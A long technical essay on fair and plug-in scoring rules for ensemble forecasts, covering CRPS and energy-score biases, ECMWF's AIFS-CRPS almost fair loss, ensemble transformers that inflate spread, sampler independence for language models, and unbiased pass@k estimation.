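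The energy score detects the two-station collapse only weakly. Its expected fair value is 0.886 for the perfect generator and 0.945 for the collapsed one, a difference of 7%. If the generator's errors have a correlation of 0.5 instead of 1, the score is 0.894, less than 1% worse than perfect. The plug-in version is even less sensitive, because its penalty on variety also applies to joint variety. With two samples, it gives 1.329 to the perfect generator and 1.330 to the one with correlation 0.5.

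Landry and colleagues note that researchers still debate how well the energy score detects wrong correlations, and they also report a variogram score. For each pair of variables, such as the temperatures at two stations, this score compares the average size of the difference in the ensemble with the observed size. It can't detect an error that shifts every variable equally, so it can supplement the energy score but not replace it.

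The two scores gave opposite results for one of their baselines, which corrected the distribution at each station separately and then restored the order of the members from the original forecast. Compared with the original forecast after a simple bias correction, this baseline improved the energy score from 21.60 to 18.82 but worsened the variogram score, computed over groups of neighbouring stations, from 7.72 to 8.14. It had improved the forecasts at individual stations but captured the relations between stations somewhat less accurately.

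### Comparing the corrections

Forecasters have four main ways to deal with ensemble size.

| Correction | What it assumes | What it estimates | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair score (Brier score, CRPS, energy score) | At least two independent draws; any shape of distribution | Score of the underlying distribution | Dependent members; members placed at quantiles; single forecasts |
| Adjustment from m to M members | Interchangeable members, with the same dependence at the new size | Plug-in score the generator would get with M members | Pools of different models, unless the formula treats each model separately; still favours the wrong spread at size M |
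| Subsampling to equal size | Interchangeable members | Plug-in score of the larger ensemble at the smaller size | Can't estimate a larger size; needs more computing; still favours the wrong spread at the smaller size |
| Fitted normal curve with bias correction | Independent, roughly normal members; more than p + 2 of them for p variables | Logarithmic score of the underlying normal distribution | Strongly skewed or many-peaked distributions; ensembles with no spread; many variables |

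The fair score makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but it assumes that the members are sampled at random. The two-member ensemble fixed at the 25th and 75th percentiles has an expected fair CRPS of 0.298σ, far better than the 0.564σ of random draws from the true distribution. Single forecasts are also a problem. *Stress-Testing Dynamical and Generative Downscaling Using Subseasonal Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (2026) uses the fair CRPS to compare products with different ensemble sizes, but drops the spread term for a product with only one member. Without that term, a single random draw from the true distribution scores 1.128σ on average, twice as much as a larger ensemble from the same distribution, so the comparison still depends on ensemble size.

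The adjustment to M members works as it does for the Brier score. For the CRPS it subtracts

(M − m) / (M(m − 1)) × (1/(2m²)) Σ_i Σ_j |x_i − x_j|

from the plug-in score. It tolerates some dependence, as long as all members are interchangeable and extra members would depend on one another in the same way. An infinite M gives the fair formula, although correlated members make the result unfair, as they do for the Brier score. Ben Bouallégue, Ferro and colleagues (2019), in *Predictive verification for the design of partially exchangeable multi-model ensembles*, extend the approach to pools of several models, where members are interchangeable only with others from the same model.

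Subsampling means drawing many random subsets of the larger ensemble, each the size of the smaller one, and averaging their plug-in scores. This is unnecessary for the CRPS and the energy score, because the average over all possible subsets equals the adjusted score exactly. It is more useful for scores with no known adjustment formula. Equal sizes don't make the comparison neutral, because with ten members on each side the plug-in CRPS still favours a generator with 83% of the true spread.

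The subsets also have to be random. *Improving sub-seasonal wind-speed forecasts in Europe with a non-linear model* (2024) compares a 200-member ensemble with a ten-member benchmark. Because the 200 members weren't interchangeable, the fair CRPS didn't apply, so the paper reduces them to ten quantiles. But ten evenly spaced quantiles of a correct normal distribution have an expected plug-in CRPS of 0.568σ, while ten random draws from it have 0.621σ. The quantiles would therefore score 8% better even if both ensembles came from the same distribution.

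When a collapsed generator produces identical members, the fitted curve's variance σ̂² is zero and the logarithmic score is infinite or undefined. The CRPS stays finite because it then equals the distance between the shared answer and the outcome. It can therefore score a language model that repeats one number, and researchers have begun to use it as a training reward for models that predict numbers.

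### Whether to correct at all

Forecasters disagree about whether a published score should describe the finite ensemble or the distribution behind it. The scoringrules library and GenCast's developers both score the finite ensemble, the developers partly because the members of a larger ensemble would not all be independent. Each GenCast forecast starts from one of a limited number of estimates of the current weather, which a traditional forecasting system supplies, and a larger ensemble has to reuse them. The fair CRPS does not account for this reuse, so it would estimate the score of an ensemble that the developers could not produce.

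Ferro recommends fair scores for ranking ensemble systems, because a plug-in score can reward a system that gives good probabilities only at its current size. Leutbecher and Baran argue that if developers can use a small ensemble to see how a change would affect a large one, they can test more changes with the same computing budget. Several recent papers on machine-learned weather models use fair scores. Kossaifi and colleagues report the fair CRPS so that the average doesn't depend on ensemble size. *Super-resolving coarse-resolution weather forecasts with flow matching* (Delefosse, Charantonis and Béréziat, 2026) reports fair versions of the Brier score, CRPS and energy score.

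Supporters of the finite score are right that sampling error harms users. If a service always fits its published curve to ten members, the uncorrected score measures the quality of that curve, and a generator with the wrong spread may produce better curves. *Evaluating ensemble forecasts by the Ignorance score* accepts this but adds that nobody should then read the individual members as possible futures. Some users do read them that way, for example when they feed each member into a more detailed regional model. These users need members that behave like real outcomes, so a fair score serves them better, even though their ensembles are also finite.

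Supporters of the fair score are right that the uncorrected score mixes a model's quality with the number of times it was run. Sop Nkuiate, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Adding AI Weather Model Ensembles to a Multi-model Probabilistic Blend*, mention this bias but don't correct for it, although Ferro and Siegert are coauthors. They compared 18 members of a physics-based British ensemble with 50 members from AIFS-CRPS, a machine-learned model trained on the almost fair CRPS, which is a mixture of the plug-in and fair versions. The British ensemble had the better CRPS for temperature at every forecast range except day five.

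If both systems had the correct distribution, the smaller ensemble's expected score would be about 3.5% worse simply because of its size. The British ensemble led on the earlier days despite this disadvantage, so its size can't explain that lead. The result on day five is less certain, because part of AIFS-CRPS's advantage could come from its extra members. The fair CRPS wouldn't completely resolve this, because the 18 members come from six successive hourly runs, three from each, and members from older runs are not strictly interchangeable with newer ones.

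## AIFS-CRPS: a weather model trained on an almost fair score

ECMWF trained its weather model AIFS-CRPS on ensembles of only two or four forecasts. The plug-in CRPS would favour ensembles with only 38% of the correct spread for two members, or 63% for four. The fair CRPS favours the correct spread, but it sometimes doesn't penalise a member, however far off it is. In *AIFS-CRPS*, Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024) therefore introduced the almost fair CRPS, which mixes the two scores.

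### Differentiating through the samples

The first machine-learned weather models were trained to minimize the squared error of a single forecast. The forecast that does this best is the average of the possible outcomes, so when a storm's position is uncertain, the model predicts a weak, smeared storm. Ensembles of such models tend to vary too little.

AIFS-CRPS takes random noise as an extra input. In each training step, M copies of the model start from the same past weather state, draw independent Gaussian noise and forecast the weather six hours ahead. At every grid point, the training program scores the M values against ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather. It then averages the scores and differentiates the average with respect to the model's parameters, which is possible because each forecast is a smooth function of the parameters once its noise is fixed.

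For the fair CRPS, the derivative with respect to one member x_i is

(1/M) × [sign(x_i − y) − (1/(M − 1)) Σ_{j≠i} sign(x_i − x_j)]

where sign is +1 for a positive number and −1 for a negative one. Training moves the member in the direction that lowers the score, so the first term pulls it towards the outcome and the second pushes it away from the other members.

Later training stages feed each forecast back in as the next starting state, for up to 72 hours, and differentiate through the whole chain. After training, forecasters can draw as many ensemble members as they like.

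### A member that can lie anywhere

Suppose that M − 1 members equal the outcome y exactly and the last one lies at y + δ. The average distance to the outcome is |δ|/M. In the double sum of the fair CRPS, the last member appears in 2(M − 1) ordered pairs with the others, each at distance |δ|, and all remaining pairs have distance zero. Dividing this sum by 2M(M − 1) gives |δ|/M again. The fair CRPS subtracts this second term from the first, so the score is zero for any δ.

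The problem is broader with two members, because the score is zero whenever the outcome falls between them. *DLESyM-Ocean* (2026), which presents a machine-learned ocean model, shows that the gradient is also zero in this case. If both members lie on the same side of the outcome, the score equals the nearer member's error, so the farther member gets no gradient.

The derivative above implies that, for any ensemble size M, the highest member gets no gradient if it lies above the outcome, and the lowest gets none if it lies below. If the generator's distribution is correct, an average of 2/(M + 1) of the members get no gradient, which is two thirds with two members, 40% with four and 12% with sixteen.

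Over many cases, the fair score still corrects a spread that is too wide, because a noise value that produces the farther member in one case produces the nearer one in another. But the update in which a stray value occurs does not correct it. In *FourCastNet 3*, Bonev, Kurth and colleagues (2025) found that the fair CRPS occasionally made early training unstable and attributed the instability to this missing constraint.

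Low numerical precision adds to the risk. Developers often train large models with 16-bit numbers to save memory and time, and rounding makes it more likely that a member exactly equals the outcome. The fair CRPS also subtracts two averages that can be nearly equal, so rounding errors can be large compared with the result.

### Mixing the two scores

The almost fair CRPS gives weight α to the fair score and 1 − α to the plug-in score. The two differ only in the credit for spread, which the plug-in score multiplies by 1 − 1/M. The mixture therefore multiplies the fair credit by

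α + (1 − α)(1 − 1/M) = 1 − (1 − α)/M

Writing ε for (1 − α)/M, the almost fair CRPS is

(1/M) Σ_i |x_i − y| − ((1 − ε)/(2M(M − 1))) Σ_i Σ_j |x_i − x_j|

When all members but one equal the outcome, this comes to ε|δ|/M, so the score now penalizes the stray member in proportion to its distance from the outcome. Lang and colleagues used α = 0.95, with four members for a version with a grid spacing of about 110 km and two for a version at about 30 km, where each member takes more computation. With two members, the penalty is 0.0125|δ|. If both lie on the same side of the outcome, the nearer one gets a gradient of 0.9875 and the farther one a small but nonzero gradient of 0.0125.

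To limit rounding errors, the training program adds up one term for each pair of members:

|x_i − y| + |x_j − y| − (1 − ε)|x_i − x_j|

The distance between two members can't exceed the sum of their distances from the outcome. So no term can be negative, and the calculation doesn't have to involve large positive and negative totals cancelling.

The mixture brings back a little of the plug-in score's preference for narrow ensembles. For normal distributions, the earlier formula for the best ratio of forecast spread to true spread still applies:

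s/σ = c / √(2 − c²), with c = 1 − ε

With α = 0.95, the ratio is 0.952 for two members and 0.975 for four. The plug-in score would need 40 and 80 members, respectively, to come as close to 1.

Much larger reductions in the credit for spread make forecasts worse. *Trajectory learning for ensemble forecasts via the continuous ranked probability score* (2025) lowered this credit in steps for a model of Lorenz '96, a small set of equations that mimics some atmospheric behaviour. The ensemble's error grew as the credit shrank, while larger values kept the members from becoming nearly identical.

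### Skill and spread in practice

Lang and colleagues compared 50-member AIFS-CRPS forecasts from February to September 2024 with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, which runs at 9 km resolution. For most upper-air variables, AIFS-CRPS was 5–20% better, with a lower CRPS and a lower ensemble-mean error. It was sometimes worse at pressures of 100 hPa or less, in the stratosphere and near its lower edge, where the training loss gave errors little weight. Individual members stayed realistically sharp over the ten days shown, whereas forecasts from a version trained on squared error became blurred.

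In a reliable ensemble, the standard deviation of the members (the spread) matches the typical error of their mean. Outside the tropics, the spread of AIFS-CRPS was too large for a range of variables, although its training score could have made it slightly too small. Spread and error also matched less well there than in the physics-based ensemble. In the tropics, after the first few days, both its spread and its error were notably smaller than the physics-based ensemble's.

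The excess probably comes from a difference between training and use. During training, all members start from the same weather state, so the noise must represent every source of uncertainty, including errors in that state. In real forecasts, the members also start from different states, with extra perturbations that ECMWF adds to make its physics-based ensemble reliable. AIFS-CRPS makes smaller errors, so it probably doesn't need perturbations that large, and revising their size improved its reliability in first tests.

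ECMWF began running the version trained with two members operationally in July 2025, under the name AIFS ENS. Lang and Magnusson, in *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, report improvements of up to 25% over the physics-based ensemble, although the physics-based ensemble remained better for wind near the ground. Haiden and Chevallier, in *Forecast performance 2025*, report that errors typically fell by 5–15%, and by about 10% for precipitation. ECMWF lists the excess spread as a known issue, with forecasts of temperature about 1.5 km above sea level over-dispersed between days two and eight.

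These results show that training on two members can produce a very good 50-member ensemble. They don't show how much the choice of α contributed, because the physics-based ensemble differs from AIFS-CRPS in almost every way.

### What other developers chose

FourCastNet 3, from Nvidia and its research partners, avoids the early instability by changing scores during training. It starts with the plug-in CRPS and 16 members, then switches to the fair CRPS, first with two members and then with four. In the last stage, half the members reuse the other half's noise with its sign reversed. This improved performance, but it makes the members depend on one another, so the score is no longer exactly fair.

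The degeneracy doesn't rule out training on the fair score. *Swift* (Stock, Arcomano and Kotamarthi, 2025) fine-tuned a generator that had already learned to turn noise into realistic forecasts in one step, using the fair CRPS with two members over up to eight forecast steps. ECMWF also used the fair CRPS without any plug-in component for AIFSgaia, a model for forecasts several weeks ahead, training on four members and issuing 200.

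| System | Training score | Preferred spread ÷ true spread | Measured spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIFS-CRPS | Almost fair CRPS, 2 or 4 members | 0.95 or 0.98 | Too wide outside the tropics |
| FourCastNet 3 | Plug-in CRPS with 16 members, then fair CRPS with 2 and 4 | 0.89, then 1 | Too wide on day one, too narrow until about day eight, then close to correct |
| Swift | Fair CRPS, 2 members | 1 | Too narrow |

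The preferred ratios assume normal distributions and independent members, and the measured spreads don't match them. The model whose final training score is best for a slightly narrow ensemble is too wide, while one trained on a fully fair score is too narrow. Once the score's bias is down to a few per cent, other things matter more, including the starting state. Bonev and colleagues suggest that FourCastNet 3 has less spread than the physics-based ensemble early on because its members all start from the same state. For Swift, fine-tuning improved the spread at longer range but worsened it over the first four days. Its developers think a better learning-rate schedule could address this.

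A fair score also guarantees the correct spread only if the model can represent the true distribution. Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025) note in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* that when the model can't, training on the CRPS tends to give narrower forecasts than training on the logarithmic score. They tested three kinds of model, from simple formulas to neural generators, on British wind speeds, and none gave reliable probabilities for extreme winds.

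A better CRPS also does not always mean a better spread. In one set of experiments in *Otter Weather* (2026), models trained with the optimizer Muon consistently had a better CRPS than models trained with AdamW, but their ensembles were more under-dispersed. The CRPS rewards both accuracy and spread, so an improvement in one can hide a loss in the other. Developers need to report the ratio of spread to error alongside the score.

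### Fine detail

A CRPS averaged over grid points ignores how the points relate to one another, which all of these systems also had to deal with. *A multi-scale loss formulation for learning a probabilistic model* (Lang, Leutbecher and Maciel, 2025) demonstrates the problem with sine waves. The outcome has a known wavelength and a random phase, and the forecasts have some other wavelength and random phases. At any single point, the possible values have the same distribution whatever the wavelength, so the averaged fair CRPS is the same for right and wrong wavelengths.

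In AIFS-CRPS this appeared as too much fine variation. Early versions developed wiggly contour lines that worsened with each forecast step, and the developers suppressed them by removing small-scale detail from the state to which the model adds its predicted change. The 2025 paper instead splits each map into a smooth part and a remainder and applies the almost fair CRPS to both. The retrained model had nearly identical skill scores and more realistic small-scale variation. In May 2026, ECMWF introduced a version of AIFS ENS that uses a multi-scale loss and no longer needs the earlier workaround.

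FourCastNet 3 adds a CRPS term for the power at each wavelength. Fifteen days into a forecast, that power was still within about 20% of its value in ERA5. Swift has no such term, and its smoother fields, such as sea-level pressure, gradually developed errors in their fine detail.

*On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models* (Lang, Leutbecher and Hatfield, 2026) tests these options within one model family. It first compares the almost fair CRPS, a fair energy score for the whole map and a fair energy score for small neighbourhoods. Outside the tropics, all three gave about the same skill. In the tropics, the neighbourhood score gave the most skill, and the whole-map score gave somewhat less than the CRPS.

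They then trained smaller models on twelve losses and compared how strongly the outputs varied at each scale. The plain CRPS and the whole-map energy score both controlled fine detail poorly, which fits the energy score's weak response to wrong correlations. Every loss that treated scales separately did better, and the weight given to each scale mattered at least as much as the type of score. The models were small and trained only briefly, so larger ones may depend less on the choice of loss.

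### Language models and other generators

A language model can't be trained through its samples in the same way, because it picks each word from a list. A tiny change in the parameters changes the probabilities, but the sampled word either stays the same or switches to a different one, so there is no useful derivative. Reinforcement learning works without one, but its training signal indicates only which samples were better, whereas the derivative used to train a weather model indicates whether each value should move up or down.

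The choice of score matters in either case. *AlignPre* (2026) post-trained a rainfall generator on a measure of single-forecast skill. When the training included no term to keep the generator close to its original behaviour, single-forecast skill rose, but the spread among four members fell by 88% and the fair CRPS worsened from 5.5 to 7.5. Swift also began with a pretrained generator, but its fine-tuning score gave credit for spread, and its long-range spread improved.

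The almost fair mixture can also be applied to the Brier score. With α = 0.95 and four samples, the best-scoring generator would predict an event of probability 0.1 with probability 0.095, whereas under the plug-in score it would never predict it. The adjusted Brier score has the same degeneracy, since it does not penalize a lone false alarm, but the mixture is less needed because the error from a wrong category is bounded. The risk returns when a language model outputs numbers, since a stray answer can then be arbitrarily large.

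## Ensemble members that see one another

In AIFS-CRPS, Lang and colleagues give each ensemble member its own noise, and the model computes each member without information from the others. Some other forecasting methods adjust each member using information from the whole ensemble. Roberts shows that training such a method on the fair CRPS can produce ensembles that vary far too much, whereas the usual error with the plug-in score is too little variation.

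These methods belong to post-processing, in which forecasters pass a weather model's output through a second model that corrects its known errors. It makes sense for the second model to use the whole ensemble, because the ensemble's mean and spread indicate what weather is likely and how uncertain it is. But the fair CRPS subtracts half the average distance between members of the same ensemble, as an estimate of half the average distance between two independent draws. If the adjustment increases the average distance between members by Δ, the score improves by Δ/2, even if each member's individual distribution stays the same.

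### Recalibration around a shared mean

Roberts begins with an idealised case. On each occasion the weather has a predictable part s. The outcome is s plus random noise, and each of N members is s plus its own noise. If s and every noise term have standard deviation 1, the raw forecasts are already perfect, because members and outcome come from the same distribution. A simple post-processing method then replaces each member x_i with

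b x̄ + c (x_i − x̄)

where x̄ is the mean of the N members. The factor b scales the mean, and c stretches or shrinks the members' deviations from it. Leaving the perfect forecasts alone means b = c = 1.

With three members, the fair CRPS is best at b = 0.75 and c = 2.37. Shrinking the mean makes sense because the average of three noisy members is a noisy estimate of s, and pulling it towards the long-run average makes it slightly more accurate. More than doubling the deviations has no such justification.

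The stretching improves the score because the members share x̄. The distance between two members grows in proportion to c, since x̄ cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Their distances from the outcome grow less, because a sample mean lies in the middle of its own sample and the members' deviations from it have a variance of only 1 − 1/N, or two thirds with three members. The score therefore rewards a spread with variance c² but penalizes only two thirds of c².

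With two members, no value of c is best. Stretching moves them farther apart on either side of their mean until the outcome nearly always falls between them, and the fair CRPS is zero whenever it does.

### Measuring the damage

Forecasters can detect this problem with the spread-to-error ratio, which compares how much the members vary with how far their mean is from the outcome:

√((N + 1)/(N − 1)) × √(average ensemble variance / average squared error of the mean)

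The variance here divides by N, so in a reliable ensemble whose members have variance σ² around s, it averages σ²(1 − 1/N). The squared error of the ensemble mean averages σ²(1 + 1/N). The factor at the front corrects for both, so a reliable ensemble has a ratio of 1 at any size. A higher ratio means the ensemble is over-dispersed. Roberts also reports a variance ratio, which divides the total variance of the members over all occasions by the variance of the outcomes.

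For raw forecasts that were perfect to begin with, recalibration gives these results:

| Members, N | Fair CRPS: spread-to-error | Fair CRPS: variance ratio | Plug-in CRPS: spread-to-error | Plug-in CRPS: variance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.45 | 2.25 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 1.24 | 1.14 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 1.04 | 1.02 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 1.02 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

Roberts's formulas imply that minimizing the fair score always gives a spread-to-error ratio of

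√(N(N + 1) / ((N − 1)(N − 2)))

The ratio depends only on the number of members, so it is the same even when the raw members vary half as much as they should. It comes within 1% of the correct value at about 200 members.

The plug-in score keeps the spread-to-error ratio at 1 because two errors cancel. It reduces the reward for spread by the factor 1 − 1/N, and the shared mean reduces the penalty for spread by the same factor. But the mean is still shrunken, so the forecasts stay too close to the long-run average and their total variance is too small. This problem doesn't show up in the ratio. Roberts considers the plug-in score a justifiable compromise when most of the variation is predictable and no better method is available. For forecasts several weeks ahead, where little is predictable, neither score is a good choice.

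The damage does not show up in the fair score when forecasts are tested at the ensemble size used in training. With three members, recalibration lowers the score from 0.564 to 0.446, an apparent improvement of 21%. But if a forecaster applies the same b and c to a very large ensemble, the formulas give an expected score of 0.725, 29% worse than leaving the forecasts alone. With ten members, the apparent improvement is 1.5%, but applying the same recalibration to a very large ensemble makes the expected score 1.6% worse.

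### Attention across members, or across time

Transformer neural networks can do the same thing using attention, which lets each part of an input draw on the others. *Self-Attentive Ensemble Transformer* (Finn, 2021) applied attention across ensemble members. *Improving medium-range ensemble weather forecasts with hierarchical ensemble transformers* (Ben Bouallègue, Weyn and colleagues, 2023) developed this into PoET, which can train on one ensemble size and run on another. Trained on 11 members and tested on 51, PoET improved temperature forecasts by up to 20% and precipitation forecasts by 2%. *Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning* (2026) applies the design to 100-member forecasts.

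Roberts compared two networks built from the PoET code. In the ensemble transformer, each member receives a weighted sum of the members' deviations from their mean, much as in the idealised case. In the trajectory transformer, attention runs across the six weeks of a single member's forecast, so the network corrects each member independently of the others. The two networks were otherwise nearly identical, and both were trained with the fair CRPS as the loss.

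Roberts used ECMWF forecasts of weekly mean temperature near the ground, up to six weeks ahead. They came from running one version of the weather model from 3,120 past start dates between 1959 and 2023, with nine members each. Roberts trained on the years through 2017, using either all nine members or a random three, and kept the later years for evaluation.

The trajectory transformer gave almost the same results with three members as with nine, and its spread matched its error. The ensemble transformer trained on nine members had a slightly better fair CRPS, but its spread was about 20% too large. Trained on three members, it had a much better fair CRPS but a spread-to-error ratio of 2.8, and its spread and error were both about ten times as large as in the raw forecasts. The formula for the idealised case predicts ratios of 1.27 for nine members and 2.45 for three, so the idealised case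 explains much of what the network learned.

Roberts then took the networks trained on nine-member forecasts and ran them on 100-member forecasts. Both still corrected systematic temperature errors, a real benefit at either size. To measure any other improvement, Roberts scored anomalies, which are departures from the normal forecast for the time of year and so exclude constant errors. With nine members, the ensemble transformer's anomalies seemed significantly better than the raw forecasts' from the second week to the sixth. With 100 members, this gain disappeared and the anomalies seemed worse than the raw ones. The trajectory transformer's results hardly changed with ensemble size, but it improved the anomaly scores little and made the first week's slightly worse. Its results show that a network can avoid the false gain, but not that it can improve forecasts beyond correcting constant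 errors.

This result comes from one weather model and one variable, and the 100-member test used only 24 start dates. It also doesn't overturn PoET's original results. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues tested on a larger ensemble than they trained on, so a gain that existed only at the training size would not have shown up in their tests. For temperature, they also used a different loss, the CRPS of a normal distribution.

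Developers who want members to share information can train on large ensembles, if the dependence fades as the ensemble grows. They can also look for a score that is fair for their kind of dependence, although Ferro showed that for some kinds none exists. A third option is to set the corrections without minimizing a score. Roberts and Leutbecher (2024), in *Unbiased calculation, evaluation, and calibration of ensemble forecast anomalies*, choose the corrections so that the spread matches the error and the total variance matches that of the outcomes. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues used a similar method as their benchmark. Minimizing the CRPS instead took about a thousand times as much computation and scored no better on a sample of the data.

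### A test for any sampler

Like the adjusted Brier score, every fair score for random samples requires outputs that are independent given the input. A developer can test any sampler for this by asking whether someone who fully knew the input and the generator's probabilities could predict one output better after seeing another.

Roberts studies only weather forecasts, so applying this test to language models is an inference from the mathematics. As with the adjusted Brier score, answers sampled in separate calls pass the test, and answers listed in one response fail. The rollouts in an ordinary GRPO group also pass. A set of answers fails if it was made by picking the eight most varied from a pool of 32, or by deleting duplicates.

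Some sampling methods produce dependent samples by design. *G2* (2025) steers each new answer away from the previous ones, and *Avoidance Decoding for Diverse Multi-Branch Story Generation* (2025) penalizes similarity to stories already written for the same prompt. These methods may produce better sets for a reader who wants variety. But under a fair score, the variety would count as a property of the model's distribution, even though part of it comes from the steering.

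The test does not measure accuracy. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (Zhao, Du and Wang, 2026) asked 11 models, including the now superseded GPT-5.2, for 1,000 random draws from each of 15 distributions, either in one response or through 1,000 separate calls. With separate calls, ten models failed a statistical test on every distribution. When the prompt specified an outcome with probability 0.7, seven models were off by about 0.3, roughly the error from always choosing the likelier answer. In the single-response lists, no model was off by more than 0.16.

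The lists came closer to the target because a model writing a list can balance its later answers against its earlier ones. A fair score would correctly rate the separate calls as poor, but it could rate the lists too highly, because answers that balance one another differ more often than independent draws would.

Even a sampler that draws each output from exactly the right distribution can produce a set with many repeats. *Arithmetic Sampling* (Vilnis, Zemlyanskiy and colleagues, 2022) in effect places all possible outputs around a circle, giving each an arc proportional to its probability. It picks a random starting point, spaces the samples evenly from there, and returns the output at each point. Each point is equally likely to land anywhere on the circle, so each output taken alone follows the model's distribution. But the points can't cluster, so the outputs repeat less often than independent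 samples would. *Improving the Diversity of LLM Outputs without a Trade-off* (Sato, 2026) also places words with similar meanings next to each other on the circle, so the samples are less likely to be near-synonyms.

Suppose a model answers "rain" with probability p, and a developer scores two such samples with the adjusted Brier score. The points lie half a circle apart, so for p up to one half they can't both land on "rain". The two answers disagree with probability 2p and then score 0. Otherwise both are "dry", which scores 1 if it rains. If the true chance of rain is q, the expected score is q(1 − 2p), which is best at p = 1/2 whatever q is. Above one half the score gets worse again. If the true chance is 10%, a model that correctly gives rain a 10% chance has an expected score of 0.08, while one that gives it 50% gets a perfect 0.

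Arithmetic sampling is still useful for estimating an average over single outputs, such as the mean quality of a translation. Vilnis and colleagues prove that such averages remain unbiased, and in their translation tests the method more than halved the standard deviation of the estimate. In the score formula, the average distance to the outcome is therefore still unbiased, and only the distance between samples is wrong. *Stochastic Beams and Where to Find Them* (Kool, van Hoof and Welling, 2019) deals with another known dependence, which comes from sampling sequences without repeats, by using estimators designed for such samples.

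*Generalized Parallel Scaling with Interdependent Generations* (Dong, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2025) presents Bridge, the closest parallel to the ensemble transformer. Bridge adds attention across responses to the same prompt while the model is writing them. Dong and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on groups of four responses and tested it on six mathematics benchmarks. Its average accuracy was 29.4% when it wrote each response alone and about 31% in groups of 4, 8 or 16. Unlike the gain in Roberts's experiment, this gain held at group sizes other than the one used in training, probably because the training reward was the correctness of each response. The model could not increase that reward by inflating the distance between responses. Adding a diversity reward based on pairs of responses would remove this protection. The same caution applies to methods that train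 a model to give several answers in one response.

Developers can also keep a dependent sampler and change which outputs they compare. If they run the whole procedure twice with fresh randomness, outputs from different runs are independent of each other. Averaging the distance over pairs from different runs, instead of the same run, makes the score fair again for the distribution of single outputs. In the rain example, the model that gives a 50% chance then scores 0.25, and the correct one scores 0.09. This method requires at least one extra run. By design, it doesn't measure how well the outputs in each set complement one another. Measuring that requires a score for the set itself.

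## Pass@k as a metric and as a training goal

Pass@k, the probability that at least one of k samples is correct, suits someone who can check every attempt, for example by running a program's unit tests, and needs only one that works. If a generator solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A benchmark's pass@k score is the average over its problems. Researchers also use pass@k with k in the hundreds to compare what a language model can solve before and after reinforcement learning, and some train models to maximize pass@k.

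### Estimating pass@k from a larger sample

An evaluator could draw k samples per problem and record whether any is correct. This gives only a 0 or a 1 for each problem, so the result is noisy. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, instead drew n samples, with n at least k, counted the c correct ones, and calculated

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k different samples that contain no correct one. Any k different samples are independent draws from the generator, so each such set fails with probability (1 − p)^k. The average over all the sets must then have the same expected value, which makes the estimate unbiased. No unbiased estimate can use fewer than k samples, because pass@k is a polynomial of degree k in p, and Frongillo and colleagues'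 limit applies.

It is tempting to put the observed success rate straight into the formula:

1 − (1 − c/n)^k

Chen and colleagues point out that this amounts to drawing k samples from the n with replacement, so the same sample can count twice. A repeated sample adds no new chance of success, so the plug-in value is too low on average. This is the same self-pair problem as before, and for k = 2 the shortfall is p(1 − p)/n, which equals the penalty in the plug-in Brier score.

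The plug-in formula underestimates pass@k only for generators whose success on a given problem varies from sample to sample. Suppose n = k = 2 and one generator solves each problem with probability 1/2. Its true pass@2 is 0.75. It gets zero, one or two correct samples with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, which give plug-in values of 0, 0.75 and 1, for an average of 0.625. A second generator always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, so its true pass@2 and its plug-in value are both 0.5. The plug-in formula therefore halves the first generator's lead, from 0.25 to 0.125.

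The bias can remain large even with many samples. For a problem with a 1% success rate, the true pass@100 is 0.634, while the plug-in estimate from 200 samples averages 0.547. Chen and colleagues found that the gap doesn't fully close when n is more than five times k, so a model can seem better just because it has more samples.

### Which distribution scores best

The unbiased estimator measures pass@k correctly, but pass@k itself can favour a generator whose outputs vary too little or too much. The following derivation applies the method used above for the Brier score to pass@k, and is not taken from a published paper.

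Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B. Among questions that the generator can't tell apart, A is right with probability q and B with probability 1 − q. If the generator answers A with probability a, its expected pass@k is

q[1 − (1 − a)^k] + (1 − q)[1 − a^k]

Setting the derivative with respect to a to zero gives q(1 − a)^(k−1) = (1 − q)a^(k−1), so the best odds of answering A are

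a/(1 − a) = (q/(1 − q))^(1/(k−1))

For k = 1 the expected score is a straight line in a, and the best generator always gives the likelier answer.

| Attempts, k | Best share of A if q = 0.7 | Best share of A if q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| 8 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| 16 | 0.51 | 0.54 |

Pass@1 favours complete collapse, pass@2 favours exactly the right probabilities, and larger values of k favour probabilities close to 50/50. Pass@2 favours the right probabilities because, with two possible answers, its unbiased estimate equals one minus the adjusted Brier score for every set of samples. For example, if one of four samples is correct, the pass@2 estimate and the adjusted Brier score are both 0.5.

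At k = 8 and q = 0.7, expected pass@8 is 0.70 for the collapsed generator, 0.983 for the generator with the right probabilities, and 0.996 for the near coin flip. The near coin flip is therefore best for someone who can check eight answers. But its samples no longer show which answer is likelier, so pass@8 is a poor guide to whether a generator's probabilities are right.

With a third possible answer, the best shares at k = 2 no longer match the probabilities of being right. If those probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the best shares for pass@2 are 2/3, 1/3 and 0. A generator with these shares never gives the third answer, and its expected pass@2 is 0.700, compared with 0.676 for one that samples with the right probabilities. Two attempts can cover at most two answers, so using one on the least likely answer is usually a waste. With eight attempts, the best shares are 0.41, 0.35 and 0.24,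 which are again too even to match the probabilities.

Developers can change the spread of a model's outputs without any training by adjusting the temperature. A higher temperature makes the probabilities of the possible next words more equal. For a single choice between two answers, temperature T raises the odds to the power 1/T, so a model whose probabilities are calibrated at T = 1 would have its best pass@k at T = k − 1. A long output involves many choices, and a high temperature makes errors more likely at each one, so the best temperature in practice is far lower, though it still rises with k. For a model with 679 million parameters, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100.

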